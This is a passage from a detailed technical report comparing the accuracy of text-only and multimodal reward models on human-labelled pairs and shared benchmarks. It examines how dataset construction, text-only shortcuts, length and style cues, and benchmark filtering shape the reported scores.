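The two accuracies on OpenAI's summaries, 70.8 and 75.5 percent, aren't a fair comparison between OpenAI's and Meta's models. The 70.8 percent figure covers only pairs in which both summaries came from the same language model. The full dataset also includes pairs from different sources, such as a model's summary and one written by a person, which are easier to tell apart. Meta's model was probably also larger and had far more training data.

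### Clear and slight preferences

Meta's annotators rated how much better the chosen answer was, so the reward models' accuracy can be broken down by strength of preference. The table shows each model's accuracy on its own kind of answer pair.

| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
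| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

A developer could get an accuracy of about 75 percent from this helpfulness model just by choosing which pairs to test it on. It would score 74.1 percent on a test with equal numbers of "significantly better" and "better" pairs, and 66.0 percent on one with equal numbers from all four ratings. It actually scored 63.2 percent because Meta's test has a larger share of close calls. Anthropic excluded the weakest preferences from its data, which may be one reason the same model scored 72.0 percent on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs.

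Part of the drop on slight preferences comes from the labels, since Meta's annotators agreed with each other less often on these pairs. A good reward model should also be less certain about them. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness-only models were well calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities matched how often they were right. For a calibrated model, a score gap of 0.2 corresponds to 55 percent accuracy, a gap of 1.1 to 75 percent, and a gap of 3 to 95 percent. The model's overall accuracy is the average of these values across all pairs in the test, so it falls when more of the pairs have small gaps.

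Pairs of better answers tend to be closer in quality and harder to rank. Anthropic's reward model scored 74 percent on answers from an early assistant, 70 percent on answers that had already won a best-of-N selection, and 67 percent on answers from models tuned with RLHF. Bai and colleagues offer three explanations for this kind of decline: telling good answers apart may take more ability, the training data contains fewer good answers, and two good answers are likely to have similar scores.

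OpenAI's reward models also matched annotators' choices less often when the summaries came from a model tuned on human feedback. They matched about 62 percent of those choices, while the larger reward model matched 70.8 percent when the summaries came from an untuned model. Annotators also agreed with each other less on the tuned model's summaries, so the reward models were not necessarily worse at judging them.

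This makes it hard to track progress by accuracy alone. Meta kept collecting comparisons from its latest chat models so that its reward model would stay accurate on the answers it had to grade. As the chat models improved, the new test pairs probably became harder, so a better reward model could have scored no higher than an older one had on easier pairs.

### Model size and amount of data

Larger models and more comparisons both raise accuracy, but slowly. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy, and doubling the model size added about 1.8. At those rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons (three doublings) adds about 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest (a little over six doublings) adds about 11.

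Because Anthropic's models also trained for a single pass, Bai and colleagues could use accuracy during training to estimate the effect of dataset size. They fitted a formula to the results on helpfulness data, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

With natural logarithms, doubling the data adds 1.0 point, close to OpenAI's estimate. Doubling the model's size adds only 0.5 points. The formula gives 72 percent for a model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons. Raising this to 75 percent would take about 590,000 comparisons, more than seven times as many. Reaching 80 percent would take over 16 million, if the trend continued that far. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

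The effect of model size is less predictable than the formula suggests. When Bai and colleagues trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons, accuracy changed abruptly between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. They suggest this may be because a model of about 6 billion parameters wrote the summaries. On Anthropic's test set, Qin and colleagues reported scores of 58.9 percent for a model with 410 million parameters, 71.7 percent for Llama-7B-chat and 72.0 percent for Llama-13B-chat. Size alone may account for much less than the full 13-point gap between the two smaller models, because they also belong to different families and only the larger one had chat training.

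Larger models aren't always practical either. InstructGPT used reward models with 6 billion parameters partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

More training data raises accuracy more on some datasets than on others. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on growing portions of four datasets. Gains were largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, at 2.4 to 4.7 points each time the data doubled. On all four datasets, models with 7 billion parameters gained less from a doubling than smaller ones did. Meta saw no plateau in its reward models' accuracy even after collecting more than a million comparisons of its own. But a very large dataset doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since Meta's helpfulness model still scored only 63.2 percent on the company's test.

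Choosing training pairs whose two answers differ more in content doesn't make up for having fewer pairs, at least in larger models. Shen and colleagues compared such pairs with the same number of random pairs. The pairs with more distinct answers often improved a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

### Length and subject matter

A reward model can get some of its accuracy from superficial cues such as length. Length was a weak cue in OpenAI's summaries because OpenAI had limited most of them to a narrow range of lengths. Always choosing the longer summary matched annotators' choices 54 to 57 percent of the time. The 6.7B reward model still relied on length slightly too much. Among summaries from a 6.7B language model, it scored the longer one higher in 60.3 percent of pairs, while annotators preferred the longer one in 56.9 percent.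 There was no such difference for summaries from a 1.3B model.

Stiennon and colleagues tested this bias by asking people to improve existing summaries. When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model preferred the edited version 89.2 percent of the time, and other annotators preferred it 88.6 percent of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version only 66.0 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for annotators. Ordinary accuracy would barely show this problem if most of the better summaries in the test were also longer.

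Subject matter has a larger effect, because people may favor a quality in one dataset and reject it in another. SteamSHP-XL, a reward model from the makers of SHP, scored 75.7 percent on SHP but 34.2 percent on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs in Meta's tests. Choosing the response it ranked lower would have scored about 66 percent on those pairs. Bai and colleagues found that their own models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than guessing on harmlessness, and vice versa. The more helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the more harmful one.

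Training on both kinds of data solves much of this problem, especially for large models. Meta still trained separate helpfulness and safety models, and each did best on its own test. Other subjects conflict less. For example, Anthropic's large reward models performed equally well on conversations and summaries when trained on both.

High accuracy on SHP may also depend on cues specific to Reddit. Meta's helpfulness model, which was trained partly on SHP, scored 80.0 percent on it. A public reward model from the Open Assistant project scored 55.0 percent on SHP but 71.7 percent on OpenAI's summaries. Votes from many readers may also be more predictable than one annotator's choice, for the same reason that majority labels are.

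### Why scores on RewardBench are higher

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a reward model picks the answer that people have verified as better in each of its 2,985 main pairs, rather than how often it agrees with annotators. Some pairs contrast working code with a buggy version, a correct mathematical solution with a wrong one, or a refusal of a dangerous request with a harmful reply. Many of the easier chat pairs contrast a strong language model's answer with a weak one's. Since the right answer is clear, a perfect reward model should score 100 percent.

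Lambert and colleagues built the benchmark partly because they considered the older test sets too noisy. They cite an accuracy ceiling of 60 to 70 percent on Anthropic's data and OpenAI's summaries, which they attribute to disagreement between annotators. That range looks more like the annotators' agreement rate than a ceiling, since Meta's helpfulness model had already scored 72.0 and 75.5 percent on these datasets.

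ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the highest-ranked open model in the 2024 RewardBench results, scored 96.9 percent on ordinary chat, 76.8 percent on difficult chat, 92.2 percent on safety and 97.3 percent on reasoning, an average of 90.8 percent. It averaged only 74.3 percent on the older test sets. Its official score was 89.0 percent because RewardBench gave the older sets half the weight of each of the other four categories.

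A model with a higher RewardBench score doesn't necessarily match human choices better. RM-Mistral-7B's official score was 79.3 percent, almost 10 points below ArmoRM's, but it did slightly better than ArmoRM on the older sets, at 75.3 percent. The contrast was greater for models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a scalar head. The researchers scored each answer by how much more probable DPO had made it. Tulu-2-dpo-70b scored 97.5 percent on ordinary chat but 52.8 percent on the older sets, barely better than guessing.

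Earlier studies had found that reward models do better on constructed pairs. OpenAI's 6.7B model, which scored 66.5 to 70.8 percent on ordinary comparisons of summaries, scored about 97 percent when the roles of the people involved were swapped in one summary. Anthropic's best reward model scored 86 percent on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In a separate Google study, people averaged 75 percent on the same set.

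Constructed pairs can also be harder than ordinary ones if their makers design the wrong answer to look good. RewardBench's difficult chat section includes well-written answers that respond to a slightly different question. Starling-RM-34B scored 91.0 percent on natural pairs from the same source and 31.3 percent on one group of these trick pairs. It seems to have rewarded polish without giving enough weight to whether the answer fit the question. Anthropic's reward model made its most confident mistakes on similar pairs, scoring a detailed but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

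Shen and colleagues found that training on larger portions of their four datasets didn't improve scores on most RewardBench tasks and sometimes lowered them. In one case, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from Anthropic's data. For this kind of test, a small dataset on the right subject can be more useful than a large general one.

Most questions in *RewardBench 2* have four answers instead of two, which lowers scores. If a model had a 90 percent chance of ranking the correct answer above each wrong one, and the three comparisons were independent, it would get 73 percent of these questions right. With an 80 percent chance, it would get 51 percent right. The real figures would be somewhat higher, because all three comparisons use the same score for the correct answer. A model that is equally accurate on each comparison could therefore score about 90 percent on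 pairs and in the 70s on *RewardBench 2*.

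## Multimodal accuracy on held-out pairs, with and without the image

Multimodal reward models score between 75 and 100 percent on held-out pairs from the dataset they were trained on, while text-only models usually score between 63 and 76 percent on human labels. Most of the multimodal figures don't measure agreement with human preferences. In several multimodal datasets, an AI model picked the better answer, or the label depends on how the two answers were produced. Models can also predict many of the labels from the wording of the answers. When researchers removed the images from both training and testing, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average.

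### Who or what decides the label

The table sorts six sources of multimodal comparisons by the origin of their labels. The figures for RLHF-V, VLFeedback and POVID come from Li, Wen and colleagues. The LLaVA-RLHF figures come from Sun, Shen and colleagues (*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, 2023). The MM-RLHF figures come from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who built the dataset (*MM-RLHF*, 2025), and from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who later trained a model on it (*DT2IT-MRM*, 2026). Arena is an organisation that ranks AI models by users' votes between pairs of answers.

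| Dataset | What decides the label | Size | Accuracy on pairs from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | crowdworkers' choices | 10,000 pairs | not published |
| Arena, votes about images | users' votes | not given separately | not published |
| MM-RLHF | annotators' rankings, plus some answers they wrote or altered | about 120,000 pairs | 75–95% |
| RLHF-V | people's corrections of a model's answer | 5,665 pairs | 87.0% |
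| VLFeedback | GPT-4V's judgements | 80,258 prompts, four answers each | 87.1% |
| POVID | errors inserted into a correct answer | 16,736 pairs | 100.0% |

In RLHF-V, annotators corrected the hallucinations in a model's answer segment by segment, according to *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023). The corrected version becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one. Because nobody has to compare the two, the accuracy ceiling set by disagreement between annotators doesn't apply.

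A high score on VLFeedback means the reward model imitates GPT-4V well. GPT-4V's judgements may differ systematically from people's, and a reward model would learn those differences. In *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026), Arena found that language models acting as judges preferred their own answers 70 percent more often than people did. That study didn't examine VLFeedback, but it shows one way AI labels can differ from human ones.

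POVID's labels are probably the most reliable of the six, because its makers deliberately added the errors to the rejected responses. They are also the easiest to predict, for reasons mostly unrelated to the images.

### Training and testing without the image

Li and colleagues trained reward models on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, one dataset at a time. They started from InternVL2-8B, kept its vision encoder fixed, and trained the rest for one pass through the data. The test sets contained 1,000 prompts from VLFeedback and 400 from each of the others, and no image appeared in both training and test data.

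They then repeated the experiment with the images removed from training, testing, or both. Without the image, a model has only the question and the answer.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | – |
| no | no | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 1.2 points |
| no | yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 1.4 points |
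| yes | no | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 points |

Some of these drops are too small to distinguish from zero. On RLHF-V, training and testing without images lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, or six of the 400 test pairs, while the margin of error for a single accuracy figure is about 3.3 points.

The last row is the best evidence that the multimodal models relied on the wording. These models had the images throughout training and could have learned to check each answer against the picture. If they had depended on doing so, removing the images at test time should have brought their accuracy close to chance, but it fell by only 2.8 points.

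Some patterns in the wording are valid signs of quality. An answer that ignores the question is worse whatever the image contains, so a text-only model should score it lower. The wording and the image can also support the same label, in which case a model that used both would lose little accuracy if one were missing. Li and colleagues call the patterns they studied text-only shortcuts because the models that learned them did much worse on other datasets.

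It is therefore more useful to compare a multimodal reward model's accuracy with that of the same kind of model without the image. On VLFeedback, accuracy is 87.1 percent with the image and 85.4 percent without it, a difference of 1.7 points. The image would look far more important if 87.1 percent were compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### Testing on a different dataset

Li and colleagues also tested each of their multimodal models on the two datasets it hadn't trained on.

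| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Accuracy averages 91.4 percent when models are tested on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1 percent when they are tested on a different one, but the six transfers between datasets vary widely. The model trained on VLFeedback did slightly better on POVID than on its own test set, probably because POVID's inserted errors are easier to spot than the differences GPT-4V judged in VLFeedback. The worst transfer was from POVID to RLHF-V, although both datasets are about hallucinations.

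Size alone doesn't explain VLFeedback's advantage. With only 3,000 of its 79,258 training prompts, the model averaged 78.8 percent on the other two datasets. Training on all of them, about 26 times as many, raised the average only to 79.3 percent. Comparing the 3,000-prompt subset with the other datasets still slightly favors VLFeedback, because each of its prompts comes with four answers. The subset could yield up to 18,000 pairs, more than POVID's 16,336 training pairs and over three times as many as RLHF-V's.

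VLFeedback may transfer better because its pairs are less uniform. POVID and RLHF-V each use a single procedure to create the difference between chosen and rejected answers, and a reward model can learn to recognise that procedure.

### What the wording gives away

Length is the simplest cue. The chosen answer is longer in 31.5 percent of POVID's training pairs, 59.8 percent of VLFeedback's and 67.8 percent of RLHF-V's. A model that learned from POVID to prefer shorter answers would be right on about 68 percent of POVID pairs but only about 32 percent of RLHF-V pairs. This reversal could explain part of the 47.8 percent result.

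A simple preference for longer or shorter answers can't explain most of the accuracy that models reach without images. Li and colleagues built length-balanced versions of the test sets by dropping pairs until the chosen and rejected answers were equally likely to be the longer one. The text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly. Always choosing the longer or shorter answer would score about 50 percent on these sets, so the models must have learned finer cues.

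One such cue in POVID is unrequested detail, because adding a hallucination to a correct answer often means adding a description that the question didn't ask for. In the bus stop example from the first section, a model trained on POVID could skip counting the people and reject the answer that mentioned a dog. That shortcut would work on POVID's pairs, where unrequested detail usually marks the altered answer, but fail whenever a good answer included some.

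Li and colleagues checked this with a POVID test pair that their models had ranked correctly. After they slightly reworded both answers, neither the multimodal model nor the text-only one scored the better answer higher. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the problem, but it fits the results in the table.

The models probably pick up these cues because they are easier to learn than visual ones. An out-of-place phrase appears directly in the text, whereas a photograph contains many shapes, textures and background details, only a few of which matter for any one comparison. If so, a more detailed view of the image should help. Li and colleagues varied the number of sub-images into which the model could divide each picture. Accuracy within a dataset didn't change. Accuracy across datasets mostly rose for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, but only modestly, and going from 6 sub-images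 to 12 barely reduced the models' reliance on wording.

Larger models have the same problem. Versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V.

### Measuring the reliance on wording

To measure this reliance, Li and colleagues defined Shortcut-Failure Degradation. They train two reward models on the same dataset from the same starting weights, one with images and one without. They then split the pairs in a different dataset into those the text-only model ranks correctly and those it ranks incorrectly. Shortcut-Failure Degradation is the multimodal model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second.

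Suppose the text-only model ranks 60 percent of the pairs correctly. If the multimodal model scores 84 percent on those pairs and 44 percent on the rest, its overall accuracy is 68 percent and its Shortcut-Failure Degradation is 40 points. A multimodal model whose errors were unrelated to the text-only model's errors would have a degradation near zero.

Across the six transfers between datasets, the actual values ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. The multimodal models tended to fail on the same pairs as models that never had access to an image.

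Some overlap in errors would occur even without shortcuts, because both models would make more errors on pairs of nearly equal answers. But this difficulty alone would lower accuracy only towards 50 percent, not below it. The multimodal models had an average accuracy of 68.1 percent and an average gap of 39.5 points. If the text-only models were right more than about 46 percent of the time, these averages would put the multimodal models below 50 percent on the pairs the text-only models got wrong. This rough calculation suggests that the shared errors came from misleading cues as well as from hard pairs.

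### Reweighting the training pairs

Finding and removing every shortcut from a dataset would be impractical, since the people who build it cannot see many of them. Li and colleagues instead use the text-only model to find the pairs where the wording alone is not enough to predict the human preference, and give those pairs more weight in training.

Two copies of the same model train side by side, one with the images and one without. For each pair, both copies produce a Bradley-Terry loss, L_image for the multimodal copy and L_text for the text-only copy. The weight of the pair is

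weight = L_text / (L_image + L_text)

and the multimodal copy trains on its own loss multiplied by this weight. The weight acts as a fixed number in each update, so the model can't reduce its loss by manipulating it.

If the multimodal copy gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.7, its loss is 0.36. If the text-only copy gives that answer a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.11 and the pair gets a weight of 0.23. If the text-only copy instead ranks the rejected answer higher, giving the chosen one a probability of 0.3, its loss is 1.20 and the pair's weight is 0.77, more than three times as large.

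Weighting schemes like this can end up emphasising bad labels. Dividing by the sum of both losses guards against this, because both copies have a high loss on a random label and the weight stays near one half. More generally, according to Li and colleagues, if the image removes a share ρ of the uncertainty that remains once the text is known, the weight is approximately 1/(2 − ρ). It is 0.5 when the image adds nothing and approaches 1 as the image removes nearly all of that uncertainty.

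After training, the developer discards the text-only copy, and the remaining model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. Its average accuracy across datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent, and Shortcut-Failure Degradation fell in all six transfers. Smaller models gained less, with increases of 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 at 4 billion.

Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset fell from 91.4 to 90.2 percent. A developer who compared the two methods only on those pairs would therefore have chosen the one that did 10 points worse on new datasets.

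### From 82 percent to 50 percent

None of these three datasets consists of people's choices between two answers, but MM-RLHF comes closer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had more than 50 annotators work for two months on about 30,000 prompts about images, video and safety. For image prompts, the answers came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open 72-billion-parameter models. Annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, explained their scores, and ranked the answers overall. Image questions that called for long answers took them more than eight minutes each on average.

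Annotators wrote or altered some of the answers in the resulting pairs. When all the models' answers were equally poor, an annotator wrote a correct one. When several were equally good, an annotator inserted errors into some of them. This turns ties into usable pairs but also introduces some of the constructed differences that made POVID so predictable.

The researchers built MM-RLHF-RewardBench from 10 prompts drawn at random from each category of the dataset. Its 170 pairs appear to come from 46 prompts, judging by the reported shares of prompts on which a model ranked every pair correctly. If models tended to get all of a prompt's pairs right or all of them wrong, the margin of error at 75 percent accuracy would approach 12.5 percentage points instead of 6.5.

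The reward model, MM-RLHF-Reward, has 7 billion parameters and uses the critic-based design described in the first section. The annotators' explanations were accurate but short, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand them into fuller critiques and trained the model to write those. They also tested simpler versions:

| Version of the reward model | Accuracy on the 170 pairs |
|---|---|
| Scores only, no critique | 75% |
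| Critiques learned from the annotators' short notes | 79% |
| Critiques learned from the expanded notes | 85% |
| Annotators' own notes supplied at test time | 93% |

The 93 percent result isn't a realistic target, because the notes give the annotator's reasons for ranking one answer above another and so nearly contain the label. The 85 percent result is for the full method. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues list the same model at 82 percent, or about four fewer correct pairs.

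On VL-RewardBench, a set of comparisons selected to be difficult, MM-RLHF-Reward scored about 50 percent overall, which can't be distinguished from guessing. It did worst on general questions, at 45.0 percent, and best on reasoning, at 57.6 percent. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had attributed another model's weak performance on their own benchmark to overfitting; that model, LLaVA-Critic, had in their view fit its training data too closely. Their own model could have done poorly on VL-RewardBench for the same reason.

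The gap between the two benchmarks seems to come from the training data rather than the critique design. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a scalar reward model, built on a newer language model, on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs. It scored 94.7 percent on MM-RLHF-RewardBench and 51.2 percent on VL-RewardBench. The different design and better base model raised the first score by about 10 points but left the second about the same.

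The suspected cause is style. The same few models answered every image prompt, and some were better than others, so a reward model can learn to recognise the better models' writing style. That would work on new pairs from the same models but fail on pairs from other models. The scores fit this explanation but don't prove it. The model trained on MM-RLHF pairs also scored 75.7 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, so it had learned something that carries over to other data.

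### Removing the bias from the data

*DT2IT-MRM*, published in April 2026, describes an attempt to build training data without such cues. For each prompt, the researchers pick one model at random from a pool of six and have it write all the candidate answers, so that the chosen and rejected answers share a style. GPT-5.2 scores the answers on six criteria, checking them against a reference answer. It scores them once as a group and once individually, and a pair stays in the dataset only if the same answer scores higher both times. Requiring this agreement guards against a judge's tendency to favour answers in certain positions.

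If all the answers to a prompt are poor, another model uses the reference answer to write a better one. If all are good, the original model answers again with noise added to the image, which tends to produce an answer in the same style but with visual mistakes. Using another model to write the better answer may reintroduce some style differences, so the researchers vary which model they use.

They add 133,000 pairs based on human judgements of generated images, in which people compared two images made from the same description. The new prompt contains both images and asks which is better. One answer reads "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and the other reads the reverse. Because the order of the images is random, the wording gives no clue to the label, and a model without the images could only guess.

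Training on those pairs alone doesn't produce an accurate reward model. A model trained on 50,000 of them scored 56.5 percent on VL-RewardBench and 65.0 percent on Multimodal RewardBench. Comparing two generated images is a different task from checking an answer against a photograph, so training on a dataset without text-only shortcuts can still teach a model little of what a test requires.

The final step cleans and adds five existing datasets, including VLFeedback, POVID and MM-RLHF. Several reward models vote on each pair, and the researchers reverse the labels that the models reject most strongly. The researchers' own model then checks the result, and other multimodal models relabel the pairs on which it disagrees. AI models may therefore have changed some of the human labels in MM-RLHF.

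The table shows how accuracy changed as they added data.

| Training data | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs only | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| New pairs and five uncleaned datasets | 77.9% | 74.2% | 92.9% |
| New pairs and three cleaned datasets, without MM-RLHF | 82.1% | 79.4% | 82.4% |
| New pairs and five cleaned datasets, with MM-RLHF | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

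Adding the uncleaned datasets lowered accuracy on the two larger benchmarks but raised it by 8 points on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, whose pairs come from one of those datasets. Adding cleaned MM-RLHF data also raised accuracy on that benchmark, by 7 points. The researchers removed training samples that overlapped with the benchmarks, so training on similar pairs was enough to produce most of this gain. MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170 test pairs, so both estimates are imprecise.

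The evidence that the new data contains less style bias is indirect. Training on 50,000 of its pairs gave 75.9 percent on VL-RewardBench, against 51.2 percent for the same number of MM-RLHF pairs, but the use of a newer AI judge with reference answers could also account for much of that difference. The researchers measured the effect of the later steps of their method separately, but not the effect of having one model write all the answers. Testing a model without images, as Li and colleagues did, would measure style bias more directly.

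*DT2IT-MRM* also casts doubt on some earlier results. According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the original evaluation of R1-Reward always placed the chosen answer before the rejected one, which would have raised the score of any judge that favoured the first answer. When they tested the released model, it scored 53.0 percent on Multimodal RewardBench and averaged 46.6 percent across VL-RewardBench's categories, far below the 76.8 and 71.4 percent given in the first section. They also report that BaseReward's category scores don't match its overall score and that nobody can reproduce them, because the model isn't public. These criticisms come from the developers of a competing model, but they are specific enough for others to check.

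Scores for generative judges vary between papers even without such errors. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 74 percent in the original paper and 58.2 percent in *DT2IT-MRM*. LLaVA-Critic scored 35 or 45 percent in the original paper, depending on the prompt, and 74.1 percent in *DT2IT-MRM*.

### How few figures rest on human choices

Most of the accuracies for text-only models in the previous section measure agreement with people who compared two answers. The only comparable in-distribution figures for multimodal models come from MM-RLHF's 170 pairs, some of which may include answers that annotators wrote or altered.

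The score-only version of MM-RLHF-Reward is the closest match to an ordinary text-only reward model. Its 75 percent accuracy matches the rule of thumb for text, but 170 pairs are too few to show that the true accuracies are equal. A newer model reached 94.7 percent on the same pairs, well above any figure in the previous section's table of human labels. Inserted errors and recognisable writing styles could both have contributed to that score, so it doesn't show that people's preferences about images are easier to predict.

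LLaVA-RLHF has the human preference labels needed to measure accuracy. Sun and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons and asked them to prioritize avoiding hallucinations over helpfulness. But they evaluated their reward model by the performance of the chatbot it helped train, and published no held-out accuracy for the reward model itself.

Arena probably has far more data, since its users' votes number in the millions. In a 2026 post on its AutoEval system, Arena describes reward models trained on users' votes and applies the method to text, images, image generation and code. Its text model predicted people's preferences 8 to 10 percent more accurately than leading language models acting as judges. The post gives no held-out accuracy for votes about images.

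It does report how well the reward models' votes reproduce Arena's rankings of AI models. For models released after the training data ended, at the end of April 2026, the rank correlation was above 0.98. Rankings are much easier to predict than individual votes. If users prefer one model's answers to another's 60 percent of the time, a reward model can misjudge many single votes and still rank the two models correctly over thousands of comparisons, as long as its errors don't favour either one. A correlation of 0.98 is therefore compatible with a single-pair accuracy of 75 percent or much lower.

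## Multimodal accuracy on shared benchmarks

The best published scores on the three main multimodal benchmarks are between 77 and 84 percent. Text-only reward models usually score between 63 and 76 percent on human labels, but the two ranges aren't comparable. The benchmarks' makers removed many pairs that were easy for models, which lowers scores, and pairs on which people disagreed, which raises them. Most of the labels also record which answer is correct, not which people prefer. Where the labels record preferences, scores look more like those for text. General models from late 2024 reached 69 percent on answers about images, and various newer models scored between 67 and 78 percent on answers about videos.

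### How researchers chose the pairs

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) draws on five existing preference datasets: VLFeedback, POVID, RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and WildVision, which collects users' votes from an online demo. Four small multimodal models judged each pair three times, with the answers in random order. The researchers kept only the 3,785 pairs that every model got wrong in at least two of its three judgments. They then discarded pairs with wrong labels, with two incorrect answers, or with answers that differed only in style, which left 932 pairs.

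Another 318 pairs came from exam and mathematics questions. Three commercial models wrote the answers, and the two answers in a pair had to be within 10 percent of each other in length. GPT-4o proposed each label, and people checked it. The small models did not filter these pairs. The full benchmark has 1,250 pairs (1,247 in later papers), of which 60 percent concern hallucinations, 25 percent reasoning and 15 percent general requests.

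*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs in six categories, collected without using judges' mistakes as a filter. For knowledge and mathematics questions, one model answered each question ten times, and the researchers paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because both answers come from the same model, their style gives little indication of which is correct. The researchers dropped the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, about 20 percent of the total. Experts then checked the reasoning in the correct answers, and the researchers dropped the flawed ones, about 40 percent.

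The labels for short visual questions, safety and coding, which make up more than half of the benchmark, come from existing answer keys or rules. Annotators compared two answers directly only in the two general categories, which make up about a quarter of the pairs.

Some of these labels are predictable without the image. In 508 safety pairs, the question asks for an unjustified guess about a person in a photograph, such as whether they are rich or poor, and the correct answer is always that this is unclear. A reward model that learned to prefer "unclear" would get all of these pairs right, which would add about 5 points to its overall score compared with guessing.

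*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,000 pairs of answers for each of four tasks. Three require generating images: making an image from a description, editing an image, and producing a mixture of text and images. The fourth is reasoning about images in the prompt.

For the three generation tasks, nine multimodal models judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded a pair if at least 90 percent of the 18 verdicts agreed. Three annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers dropped pairs with widely differing ratings, an average near the midpoint or a tied vote, which left about half. The annotators agreed with each other 95.6 percent of the time on these pairs. The researchers used the same ratings to choose which pairs to keep, so a new annotator would probably agree with the labels slightly less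 often.

The reasoning labels are based on correctness. The preferred answer had to reach the right conclusion, and all three annotators had to find its reasoning free of major errors. The rejected answer either reached a wrong conclusion or had reasoning that all three annotators judged badly flawed.

### How selection changes the score

Keeping only the pairs that some models get wrong also lowers the scores of other models. Suppose each model is right on 90 percent of the easy pairs, which make up three-quarters of a dataset, and on 30 percent of the hard pairs, where the better answer looks worse. Each would score 75 percent on a random sample. Now suppose the dataset keeps only the pairs that four such models all get wrong. If their errors are independent within each group, all four get an easy pair wrong with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, and a hard pair with probability 0.7⁴, or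 24 percent. Almost all the remaining pairs are therefore hard, and a fifth model of the same ability would score about 30 percent. A better model, right on 95 percent of the easy pairs and 60 percent of the hard ones, would score 86 percent on the random sample and 60 percent on the filtered pairs.

Google's Gemini models scored above 95 percent on random pairs that Li, Wei and colleagues drew with the same mix of tasks as VL-RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench itself, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.2 percent and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 57.6 percent.

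The effect is strongest for the models that did the filtering. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four, scored 19.1 percent on hallucination pairs and 31.6 percent on general pairs, but 51.1 percent on the reasoning pairs, which it hadn't filtered. During filtering, it had misjudged every hallucination and general pair in the benchmark, so it scored above zero on them only because some of its verdicts changed on a second attempt. A score far below 50 percent on this benchmark therefore doesn't mean a model would usually prefer the worse answer in ordinary use.

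Multimodal RewardBench 2 uses a milder filter. It removes pairs on which the judges agree, including the easy pairs and some that they all judged wrongly. The nine judges included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, which may give Gemini 3 Pro a small advantage on the three generation tasks.

Cleaner labels raise scores. *RubricRM* (2026), a study of reward models for generated images, reports scores on an older benchmark, GenAI-Bench, and on a verified version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.9 percent on the original and 84.8 percent on the verified version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 67.8 to 77.4 percent. When a benchmark removes doubtful labels and also filters for difficulty, which lowers scores, its score alone doesn't show how large either effect is, and there is no simple way to convert it into accuracy on a random split.

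### Overall and macro accuracy

Papers report two averages for VL-RewardBench. Overall accuracy is the share of all pairs that a model gets right. Macro accuracy is the average of the model's scores in the three categories, so each category counts for a third. In overall accuracy, hallucination pairs count for 60 percent and general pairs for 15 percent.

Whether models are ranked by overall or macro accuracy can change which of two comes out ahead. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 72.5 percent on hallucinations, 64.2 percent on reasoning and 50.8 percent on general requests, for an overall accuracy of 67.2 percent and a macro accuracy of 62.5 percent. IXC-2.5-Reward, a scalar reward model with 7 billion parameters, had a slightly lower overall accuracy of 65.8 percent but a much higher macro accuracy of 70.0 percent, according to *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025).

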